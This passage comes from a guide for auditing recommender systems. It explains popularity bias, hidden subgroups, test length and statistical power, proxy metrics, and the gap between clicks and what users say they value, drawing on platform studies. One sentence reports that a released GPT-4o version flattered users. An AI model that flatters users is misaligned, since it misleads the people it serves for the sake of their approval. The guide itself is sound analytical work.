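Exploration doesn't always work. On the feed of the shopping service Taobao, only 6.2% of what people saw came from categories they hadn't recently encountered, according to *From Waste to Discovery* (2026). Simply forcing in more of these items produced no measurable gain and risked lowering engagement. The ranking model had little information about how a particular user would respond to an unfamiliar category, so it relied on what the whole population liked. Its predictions were too high and often in the wrong order.

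A more selective method did better. Of the items it showed, 85.9% came from unfamiliar categories, and users properly viewed them at 1.03 times the platform's average rate. Users were evidently willing to watch unfamiliar items if the system chose them well. A failed attempt to force variety into a feed is therefore weak evidence that users don't want variety.

### Popularity bias

*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items over items that would suit a particular user better. An auditor can begin by measuring how concentrated exposure is. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) uses the share of exposure going to the top 1% of items, the share going to the bottom 50%, and the percentage of promoted items that reach a minimum level of exposure. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a study of Twitter, the top 1% of users received about 77% of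 views on posts from accounts the viewer followed, and close to 99% on some kinds of recommended posts from accounts the viewer didn't follow.

Some posts deserve a larger audience, so concentration alone doesn't prove bias. A better test is to reduce the advantage of popular items and see whether engagement falls. *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack* (2025) did this in a video recommender by correcting each item's score for how often people had already seen it. Recommendations favouring popular items fell by 40% and the number of distinct items retrieved rose by 25%, while engagement held steady. So at least some of the popular items' advantage came from exposure rather than users' preferences.

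Giving every item a fair share of exposure is a different aim from serving every user well. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) point out in *User-Item Fairness Tradeoffs in Recommendations* that methods that guarantee exposure for neglected items necessarily give some users worse recommendations. An auditor checking whether niche users are losing out needs results for those users, because a more even spread of views across items doesn't show which users benefited.

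### Variety for each person and for everyone

Each person can see more variety while the group sees less. Suppose four readers each follow a different columnist, and a recommender persuades them all to follow the same two of those four instead. The average number of columnists per reader rises from one to two, which looks like an improvement, but the group now reads two columnists instead of four, and the other two have lost their only reader.

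Studies have found effects in both directions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes experiments on YouTube in which recommendations increasingly went to a small fraction of videos. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who joined Spotify listened to a wider range of music. The wider range made any two listeners more likely to overlap, but after adjusting for it, the study found that their listening became less alike.

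*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment on Spotify's podcast recommendations, all of which aimed only to increase listening. Personalised recommendations increased listening, but each person listened to a narrower range of podcasts, and different people's choices became less alike. An auditor should therefore measure variety both within each person's choices and across the whole service.

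Variety may also matter for retention. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) scored over 100 million users by how similar the songs they played were to one another, calling those with narrow tastes specialists and those with broad tastes generalists. They also checked which users from an earlier month had left a year later, comparing people who had played similar numbers of songs.

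| Paying users | Share who left within a year, relative to the overall average |
|---|---|
| Least active specialists | 30 percentage points higher |
| Least active generalists | 5 points higher |
| Highly active specialists | 3 points higher |
| Highly active generalists | 7 points lower |

Songs that Spotify's algorithms chose were usually less varied than songs the same people chose for themselves. The data are correlational, so they don't show that narrow recommendations drive people away. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that varied listening and loyalty might both be signs of an enthusiastic music lover.

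Their randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that an average can hide different needs. Ranking songs by their relevance to a user's tastes worked for both groups, but it mattered much more to specialists. *Follow the guides* (2021) divided music listeners into four types and found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could have opposite effects on variety depending on the type.

### Whom the average counts

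An average also depends on how much data each source contributes. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users commonly produces most of the engagement. If one reader clicks 91 times and nine others click once each, the 100 clicks mostly reflect one person's taste. Calculating an average for each reader, then averaging those results, gives all ten readers the same weight.

Averages give no weight to people who have already left. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows in a theoretical model that a launch test weights groups by their numbers under the existing algorithm, even though a new algorithm might change who stays. For example, suppose 100 sports fans and 100 science fans join a news app each month. Sports fans stay for nine months and science fans for one, so at any time the app has 900 sports fans and 100 science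 fans.

A new ranking lowers the sports fans' ratings by 1 point and raises the science fans' by 5. The launch test would show an average change of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, and the app would reject the ranking. But if the ranking shortened the sports fans' stay to eight months and lengthened the science fans' to nine, the app would eventually have 1,700 readers instead of 1,000. To check for this kind of error, an auditor can compare the mix of people who join a service with the mix who use it.

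### Hidden groups in classifiers

Averages cause the same trouble for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many archived hospital X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" were taken after treatment and show the tube, so a classifier trained on them may partly learn to recognise tubes.

Suppose a hospital tests such a classifier on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs (the numbers are invented).

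| X-rays of collapsed lungs | Number | Found by the classifier | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Without a chest drain | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

The overall figure is 86%, but the classifier misses half of the patients without a drain. It is most useful for these patients, because those with a drain already have a diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*. The data contain distinct groups that the labels don't separate, so nobody reports the results for each group.

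A larger test set from the same archive would give a more precise estimate of the same misleading average. To find the failure, someone has to know that drains matter and record which images show one.

### How to look for lost groups

The auditor begins by breaking results down by characteristics that the service already records, such as language, device, location and length of membership. *Enhancing Playback Performance in Video Recommender Systems* (2024) reported that, in a live test in 2023, a system for slow internet connections raised watch time by 0.839% overall and by 44.45% in poor network conditions. Unless watch time fell elsewhere, those conditions accounted for less than 2% of the total. A change that caused an equally large drop in those conditions would have lowered total watch time by less than 1%, and a team might have accepted that in exchange for some other benefit.

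The auditor can also sort search queries, topics or types of complaint from common to rare, then compare error rates along the list. Models that predict survey answers need this check too. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model performed differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics.

When checking for possible harms, it helps to group people by how much of the material they already see. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) found that 1.8% of users accounted for 80% of visits to videos from "alternative" YouTube channels. We can learn very little about these people from an average across all users.

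*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, found that slanted recommendations had little effect on political beliefs. The four experiments had about 9,000 participants in total and two types of recommendation. If 1.8% of the participants were heavy viewers of this kind, each group in each experiment would have contained only about 20 of them. The result is good evidence about short-term effects on typical viewers but not about these heavy viewers.

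In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), researchers replaced some users' personalised feeds with random posts for most of 2023. Users with a near-average interest in toxic posts saw little change in what the feed showed them. Exposure to toxic posts fell most among users with a strong interest in them. Reporting only the average would have hidden this difference.

The auditor also looks at the worst results, whichever group they come from. One way to measure these is conditional value at risk, the average outcome among the worst-off share of users, such as the bottom 5%. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses it to train a recommender, because ordinary training on averages does not account for serious errors for the users it serves worst. An auditor can use the same measure without having to name the groups beforehand.

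Finally, the auditor searches for groups that nobody has labelled. A simple method is to read a few hundred of the worst errors and write down what they have in common. In the pneumothorax example, a radiologist who looked at the missed cases would probably soon notice that the patients had no chest drains. Software can also cluster similar cases so that the auditor can compare error rates between clusters. Specialists may know of important subtypes that the labels don't separate, and front-line staff may recognise groups from complaints.

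An auditor who examines errors and clusters will still miss people whom the system has never given a chance to respond. In the model with popular and niche items, niche users would appear to behave normally in every breakdown of the data from the policy that shows only popular items. The auditor therefore also needs to check what each group has seen.

### How subgroup results mislead

Small groups give unreliable results. If a system fails 3 of 20 people in a group, the observed failure rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. Estimating the rate of a rare event takes a far larger sample than estimating an overall average. An auditor who finds no significant difference in a small group should report the range of possible effects, because the group may just have been too small to show a difference.

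Testing many groups produces false alarms. With a 5% significance threshold and 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ when none really does. To limit this, the auditor can name the most important groups before looking at the results. The auditor can also divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25%, but this makes real effects in small groups even harder to detect. If a search turns up a group that wasn't named in advance, the auditor should confirm the result on fresh data. The worst result among 20 groups is probably due partly to chance, so it will usually be less extreme in the new data.

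The way the auditor defines a group can also create a misleading difference. Suppose a new feed makes casual users watch more, and the auditor compares "heavy viewers" with and without it. The new feed's heavy viewers include many formerly casual users, so the two groups contain different kinds of people. Grouping people by their behaviour before the change avoids this.

Even a correct breakdown is a set of averages. If a change helps half of a group and harms the other half equally, the group's average won't move. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm to an individual by comparing their outcome with what would have happened to them under a different policy. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so estimates of individual harm need assumptions that estimates for whole groups don't. Complaints and interviews can suggest where a group's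 average hides opposite effects, and the auditor can then divide that group further if it is large enough.

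## Check whether the test is long and large enough to show slow or faint effects

Large online services test most changes before launch, usually for a week or two, and release those that improve the chosen metrics. Testing is worthwhile because people are bad at guessing which ideas will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric the team hoped to raise.

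A launch test also favours changes with quick, large benefits, because the decision can't account for effects that appear after the test ends or are too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose the news app tests four changes for two weeks each and releases those that raise clicks (the numbers are invented).

| Change | Clicks after two weeks | Readers after a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
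| Vaguer headlines | +2% | −1% | Release |
| Faster pages | +1% | +1% | Release |
| Fewer notifications | −1% | +2% | Reject |
| Corrections at the top of stories | No detectable change | +0.5% | Reject |

Although nobody misread a test, the two changes that the app releases cancel each other out within a year, and the two it rejects would have brought in 2.5% more readers. In 2025, OpenAI relied partly on short tests of this kind when it released a version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users.

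An auditor can start by listing the changes proposed in the past year, with the length of each test, the metric used to decide whether to adopt the change, and the smallest effect the test could detect. The list should include rejected changes, because if a change was rejected before its benefit could appear, the record of that rejection is the only evidence that a benefit may have been missed.

### Results that changed with time

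In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on its homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but that by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A team that judged the change on three weeks of watch time would have rejected it.

The public accounts of this test differ slightly. Cunningham and colleagues take their figures from a 2017 book that quotes the YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow. Goodrow also wrote YouTube's own account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, which gives the gain as 0.5% over two and a half months and doesn't mention an early loss. The two accounts aren't independent. They agree that watch time ended up higher, but the size of the gain is less certain.

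Facebook ran a similar experiment in reverse. It gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which promote or demote posts according to how good they are. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts, made the most difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. The one-month result comes from a leaked company document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. One plausible explanation is that people open misleading posts until they learn to distrust the feed, but the experiment measured only activity.

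Longer tests don't always make engagement-based ranking look worse. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, they spent 3% less time on it after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. In experiments in 2020, a similar change cut time by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The feeds and years differed, so the length of the tests may not explain the whole gap. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. These results give little support to the idea that time spent on a chronological feed recovers once people get used to it.

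Reversals may also be unusual. Kohavi and colleagues looked for tests in which a statistically significant effect reversed and became significant in the other direction as users got used to a change, but found none. More often, a significant effect grew in the same direction. They advise teams to abandon changes that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks.

This is good evidence against extending every test, but the longest test whose length they give ran for 47 days, so their search is weak evidence about effects that take a year or two. Much of their work also concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where people can usually tell quickly whether they have found what they wanted. Long tests are most worthwhile when someone can name a reason the effect would be delayed, such as trust that wears away or a habit that takes months to form.

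### Choosing a different metric

Some apparent conflicts between short and long tests come from the choice of metric. Until 2012, YouTube's system rewarded videos that attracted clicks, including clicks from people who left within seconds. When its engineers added watch time to the recommendations, views fell by 20% at once, but YouTube wrote in 2012, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that the time people spent watching rose immediately. People often cite this as accepting a short-term loss for a long-term gain, and Cunningham and colleagues do report a long-term increase in retention. But YouTube would have had reason to approve the change on the first day if it had judged a launch test on watch time, even though it would have rejected the change if it had judged the test on views.

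Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* that in 2013 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. A YouTube executive defended the metric in court as a measure of value to users, not of addiction. But YouTube had already looked for a better measure. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. People familiar with its plans described two newer metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

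A Bing test shows more clearly how metrics can mislead. A fault gave some users very poor search results, and Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts now looked better than the results. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the fault looked like a success by those measures.

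To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20,000 queries. A fault raises queries per session to 2.5 and drives some people away, so sessions per user fall to 9. The total rises to 22,500. Sessions per user would have to fall below 8, a loss of more than a fifth, before the harm showed up as a drop below the original 20,000 queries.

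Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure, since satisfied users come back more often. They treat fewer queries per session as an improvement only if users complete their task, because a drop could also mean that they gave up. An auditor can split other totals in the same way. If a total rises because users need more steps to complete the same task, a longer test may eventually show the harm, but a better metric can show it sooner.

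### How Google measured a slow effect

People who see many poor adverts learn to ignore adverts, which advertisers call ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how three Google researchers measured ad blindness on the company's search pages.

Running a long test was not enough to measure how users changed. If one group sees more adverts than another, its clicks differ both because the pages are different and because the users have gradually changed. The change in users often has a much smaller effect, so a seasonal shift in how people respond to the pages can hide it. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for such shifts with a statistical model.

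The redesigned experiment first showed both groups identical pages to check that the groups were alike. One group then saw the new version, typically for about three months. Afterwards, both groups saw identical pages again, so any remaining difference between them had to come from what users had learned.

Suppose the usual page gets 5 ad clicks per 100 searches and a page with more ads gets 8 (invented numbers). During the test, the extra ads appear to raise clicks by 60%. When both groups return to the usual page, the group that saw more ads makes 4.8 clicks per 100 searches. Its members have become 4% less likely to click ads on the same page, a drop hidden by the 60% gain during the test.

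However, the answer comes only after the test has ended. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers showed the new page to a fresh random group every day, drawn from people who almost always saw the usual one. This group and the long-term group saw the same new page, but only the long-term group had months of experience with it, so the difference in their behaviour showed how much users had learned so far.

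In the ten changes they plot, learning was fast at first and then levelled off, roughly following an exponential curve:

effect on day t = final effect × (1 − e^(−rt))

Here r is the speed of learning. If half of the final effect appeared within 30 days, a two-week test would capture only 28% of it, while a 90-day test would capture 88%. (The 30 days are an assumption for illustration.)

Users' willingness to click on adverts depended on the quality of the adverts they had already seen. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this, and over two years it roughly halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited. They were judging their employer's decision, but their finding went against the assumption, which short tests might have supported, that more adverts bring in more money.

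The same kind of lasting effect caused problems for engineers at Bing, who often reused groups of users from one test in the next. Some groups still differed after the first test had ended. After one 47-day test, the difference took about three weeks to fade. In another case, a fault gave users a really bad experience, and their behaviour had still not fully recovered three months later. A company can therefore look for slow harm with little extra work if it keeps logging both groups after a test ends.

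### Early trends that are only noise

It is also easy to see a slow effect where none exists. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from a test in which both groups received exactly the same thing. The supposed new feature appears to start about 1% below the existing version and climb steadily over four days, so a hopeful team would conclude that users were starting to like it.

The climb came from averaging more data. Results from the first day are very noisy, and the running average moves towards the true value of zero as more days are added. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected to contain 95% of three-week results. For the average of the first two days, the chance is 55%.

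Choosing the length of a test in advance prevents a team from extending it until the trend looks right. Kohavi and colleagues recommend at least a week, because people behave differently on different days of the week. If a team suspects that old habits or novelty are distorting the result, it can look separately at new users, who never used the previous version.

### How many people a test needs

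A faint effect calls for a large test. For two groups of equal size, statisticians use this rule of thumb:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, δ is the smallest effect the test should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ on the outcome. A test of this size has 80% power, so it will detect a real effect of size δ four times out of five. With a 5% significance threshold, it will show an effect one time in twenty when there is none.

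The number 16 follows from the chosen power and threshold. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). For 80% power at the 5% threshold, δ must be about 2.8 times that standard error (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or about 16σ²/δ².

| Smallest effect to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 |
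| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 160,000 |
| A 1-in-10,000 harm becoming a fifth more common | About 4 million |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. For the rare harm in the last row, σ² is about 0.0001, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is its rate multiplied by one minus its rate. An increase of a fifth is 0.00002, so n is 16 × 0.0001 / 0.00002², or 4 million people per group. About 400 people would be harmed in the group without the change and 480 in the group with it. With 100,000 people per group, the expected numbers would be 10 and 12, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

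Tests that rely on surveys need even more people, because most people don't answer. If 2% of users respond, a test that needs 160,000 answers in each group has to survey 8 million people in each. Adjusting for people's answers from before the test can reduce this number. If those earlier answers explain half the variation in later ones, the test needs only half as many people.

Running a test for longer usually brings in more users but doesn't always make the result more precise. For sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that differences between users grew faster than the average as the weeks passed. This almost exactly offset the benefit of more users, so the precision of the estimated percentage change varied by less than 10% over 31 days. To show a faint effect on such a measure, a test needs more users each day. It needs more days only if the effect is slow.

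Faint effects can also add up. Suppose a company releases 20 changes in a year, each of which lowers users' trust by 0.01 standard deviations. A launch test with 10,000 people in each group would miss each effect about nine times out of ten, so the company would probably notice only one or two of the 20. If the company withheld all 20 changes from one group, and the effects add together, that group's trust would end the year 0.2 standard deviations higher than everyone else's. A survey could detect that difference with 400 people in each group. It wouldn't show which changes caused the difference, but it would give the company a reason to investigate.

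### Small effects on attitudes

According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. On most IQ tests, which have a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be less than one point. Detecting an effect that small takes at least 6,400 survey answers in each group, and launch tests rarely collect that many.

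Satisfaction with the service itself is nearly as hard to change. Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking, which favoured what the company called meaningful social interactions, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Even large changes generally made no significant difference to whether users thought Facebook cared about them. A 2020 internal document described such sentiment measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

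As a result, companies usually decide based on clicks, even when they want satisfied users. A company can survey its users regularly and show the results beside the number of clicks, but if clicks produce a clear result every fortnight and the survey almost never does, the survey will rarely change a decision.

Some of the null results come from tests large enough to be informative. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its new ranking with a group kept on the old ranking for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were the same size, the survey would usually have detected an effect of 0.018 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that the change had little effect on the average user's well-being within six months.

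Narrower outcomes are easier to change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison, such as feeling worse about oneself after seeing others' posts, fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. In another Instagram test, users reported bullying that was less severe but no less common. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise general well-being. An auditor should therefore look for an outcome that the change should directly affect. For a new limit on messages from strangers, that means asking teenagers about unwanted messages as well as their satisfaction with life.

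Larger changes to ranking may also have larger effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 adults and randomly assigned them to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* explains that a browser extension changed what participants saw on three platforms at once for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Polarisation fell, and the changes also had statistically significant effects on positive experiences and active time. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no significant effect on polarisation.

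Even this experiment was small for the effects involved. Six equal groups would have about 1,560 people each, enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between one alternative and the usual feed. Pooling the five alternatives and comparing them with the usual feed would lower the detectable difference to about 0.08, and adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower it further. A null result for a single ranking would therefore be weak evidence that the ranking had no effect. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants who used the same platforms on their phones would still have seen their usual feeds there.

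### What a null result leaves open

A null result from a well-run experiment limits how large the average effect could be for the people, period and change it tested. The existing results are good evidence that altering one person's feed for a few months doesn't greatly change their politics or happiness, but they don't show that ranking has no effect on society.

A small average effect can matter at the extremes. Suppose well-being follows a normal distribution and people more than two standard deviations below the average need help, which is 2.28% of users. If a change lowers everyone's well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, the share below that original threshold rises to 2.56%. On a service with 100 million users, that is about 280,000 more people. A null result doesn't show that this has happened, but an auditor can ask whether the test was large enough to rule it out.

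Experiments on individual users also can't show how other people would respond if a change applied to everyone. Writers have little reason to change what they post if a company hides angry posts from only 1% of readers. If it hid them from everyone, writers might switch to a calmer style or find another way to provoke. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say changes in ranking affect them, and that experiments on individual readers don't capture this. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the same limitation in advertising, where tests on users can't show how advertisers or website owners will respond.

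Someone in a test of a less divisive feed still talks to friends who see the ordinary one. Their conversations may make the two groups more alike, both by reducing the effect of the change and by passing some of it on to the comparison group.

The software can also carry effects between groups. Search engines often use past clicks to order results, and *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* cites a study in which using this information improved performance by up to 31%. If people in the test group click on a result more often, the system may move it up for the comparison group too. The same problem affects ordinary launch tests of exploration.

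Companies can reduce these problems by randomising larger units, but this makes the sample smaller. They might give a new ranking to every user in some cities and none in others, or assign search queries instead of people. With 25 cities in each group, the rule of thumb gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.8 standard deviations. This is a smaller effect than it would be for individuals, because city averages vary much less, but it is still large compared with the ordinary differences between cities.

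### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Companies can't wait a year for every decision, so they look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several such measurements into a *surrogate index*. An analyst first fits a model that predicts the later outcome from the early measurements, using records of past users for whom both are known. In a new experiment, the analyst records only the early measurements, feeds them into the model, and compares the average predictions for the two groups.

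Suppose 60% of readers who open the news app on at least five days in their first two weeks still use it a year later, compared with 20% of other readers (invented numbers). Without a new feature, 30% of new readers open the app that often, so predicted one-year retention is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. The feature raises the share of frequent readers to 35%, which raises predicted retention to 34%. After two weeks, the team can therefore estimate a long-run effect of 2 percentage points.

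This works only if the feature affects retention entirely through the early measurements. Among readers who open the app equally often, those with the feature must be just as likely to stay as those without it. The link between early visits and retention must also be the same for the new users as for the old ones.

Now suppose the feature is insistent notifications. Because of them, 5% of readers open the app more often but are no more likely to stay, and the notifications annoy everyone enough to lower retention by 1 percentage point. Actual retention falls to 31%, although the surrogate index gives 34%. The past data were accurate, but they described people who had chosen to open the app, whereas notifications prompted these extra visits.

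In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so many doctors prescribed them, believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed.

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths over an average of ten months | Share who died |
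|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs had reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate, in the patients they went on to harm. Irregular beats predicted death among untreated patients, but the drugs also had other effects on the heart, probably including triggering more dangerous rhythms. Counting irregular beats couldn't detect that harm, so a larger trial using the same surrogate would only have shown more precisely that the drugs suppressed those beats.

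Software companies run into milder versions of this problem. At Spotify, people who like a song often intend to return to it, so likes can help predict retention. But a team could also get more likes by making the button bigger. Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes experiments in which a proxy of this kind rose by 20% but the long-term measure later barely moved. This can be harder to notice when the proxy is a forecast of a customer's lifetime value, because the team may not know that the formula relies heavily on likes.

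Schultzberg recommends using several different proxies because a team is unlikely to inflate one without harming the others. That helps against a team that pursues a single number, but it wouldn't have saved the patients in CAST if every proxy had measured irregular heartbeats. He also suggests a more direct check. After a launch test, Spotify often keeps 10% of users on the old version for several weeks and measures retention at, for example, six weeks.

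Google's work on ad blindness provides a stronger kind of surrogate. The model learned from past experiments rather than from the habits of past users, and each experiment had measured how a change in the adverts altered behaviour over several months. Its predictions were therefore based on the effects of changing ad quality rather than on a correlation between quality and clicks. However, there were few experiments to learn from. The model worked for a relatively large class of changes to adverts but not for changes to the design of the page, which Hohnhold and colleagues found much harder to predict. A company using a surrogate should record its predictions and the results it later measures, separately for each type of change.

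### What companies mean by long-term value

Recent industrial research often claims to optimise long-term value, but "long-term" can mean a very short period. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking method for the shopping service Taobao that models "long-term user value". In the main system, this value is the total a customer spends over four days.

The method addresses a weakness of surrogates. It combines 17 predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a purchase above a certain price, into one score for each product. It searches for the combination that would increase spending most if the score rose by 5%, rather than the one that best predicts spending. The researchers estimate that this rise in the score would increase spending by 5.3%, compared with 2.2% for a combination chosen for prediction alone.

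These estimates come from a model trained on past behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between customers could bias them. Their live test is better evidence. Over 41 days, the method raised spending and clicks by 0.36% each and the number of purchases by 0.12%, compared with a conventional prediction of spending. However, a purchase that a customer regretted a month later would still count in full towards the four-day total.

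Other companies use longer periods and different outcomes. Schultzberg gives retention as Spotify's usual long-term goal, and Zhang and colleagues cite systems that reward quicker return visits or ask users whether they intend to return. These outcomes are closer to a lasting benefit than a click is, but they still measure whether people come back or spend money. An auditor checking a claim about long-term value should ask which outcome it refers to, how many days it covers, and when the company last checked the prediction against a longer experiment.

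## Compare what people do with what they say they value

Return visits and spending measure behaviour, even when a company tracks them over a long period. They don't show whether people are glad they opened, watched or bought something. To find out, the auditor asks users about a random sample of the items the service showed them and compares their answers with the behaviour the system learned from.

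For the news app, the question might be "Do you want to see more stories like this?" An invented set of results could look like this:

| Kind of story | Readers who opened it | Readers who want more like it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather warnings | 50% | 60% |
| Celebrity gossip | 30% | 20% |
| Match reports | 25% | 45% |
| Council reports | 5% | 40% |

Gossip ranks second by clicks but last by what people say they value, and council reports rank last by clicks. Weather warnings rank first on both measures, so clicks seem to be a reasonable guide there. The auditor is looking for the kinds of item whose position differs between the two rankings.

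The survey sample has to include items that people ignored. Of every 100 readers who saw a council report, 40 want more but only 5 opened it, so a survey of those 5 would miss at least 35 of the 40. Cunningham and colleagues note that surveys about individual items produce little data, but that random sampling gives them an advantage over clicks and controls such as "see less", which some people use far more than others.

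### An impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company that only wants its users to be happy can make them worse off by studying what they do. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

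Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who views items one after another. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without deciding to. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, knowing how a visit turns out on average. The researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones.

The model has four quantities:

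- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user could have done instead of viewing one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one, which the paper calls moreishness.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user is stuck until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the two phases gives:

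session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the reflective self wants 5 items on average and gains 5 units from them. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| p | Items the user wanted | Further items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
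| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The visit in the last row never happens, because a user who expects to lose 4 units stays away, and the platform records a session length of zero. As the platform raises p, sessions double from 5 items to 10, and then the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest exactly where the user gains nothing from visiting.

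Retention would not give an earlier warning in this model, because users keep coming back as long as their net utility is above zero. Someone gaining 0.1 from each visit looks as loyal as someone gaining 5.

You can't distinguish this from a real improvement by session length either. Suppose two teams start from the first row. One raises p to 0.75, while the other keeps p at zero and raises q to 0.875 by finding content that holds the reflective self's interest. Both lengthen sessions from 5 items to 8, but the first team lowers utility from 5 to 2 and the second raises it to 8.

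Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because moreish content may be more valuable too. If v rose by 0.8 for each unit of p, utility would rise from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then fall to 4.2 at p = 0.8. Engagement would therefore be a good guide to utility only at lower values of p.

This problem doesn't depend on advertising. The platform in the model aims to make users happy and treats longer sessions as a sign that they are. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider whose browser plug-in re-ranked the feed using the same records would have to make the same assumption. A company that changed how it made money would still need other evidence to identify which sessions people regret.

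Users in the model are probably wiser than real people, who may misjudge how a visit will go and keep returning at p = 0.9, losing 4 units each time. The model also leaves out how an addictive habit can change what someone enjoys later.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests that ranking systems readily learn impulsive behaviour because fast reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person. This makes them easier for a model trained to predict behaviour to learn. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

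### What Twitter users said about their feeds

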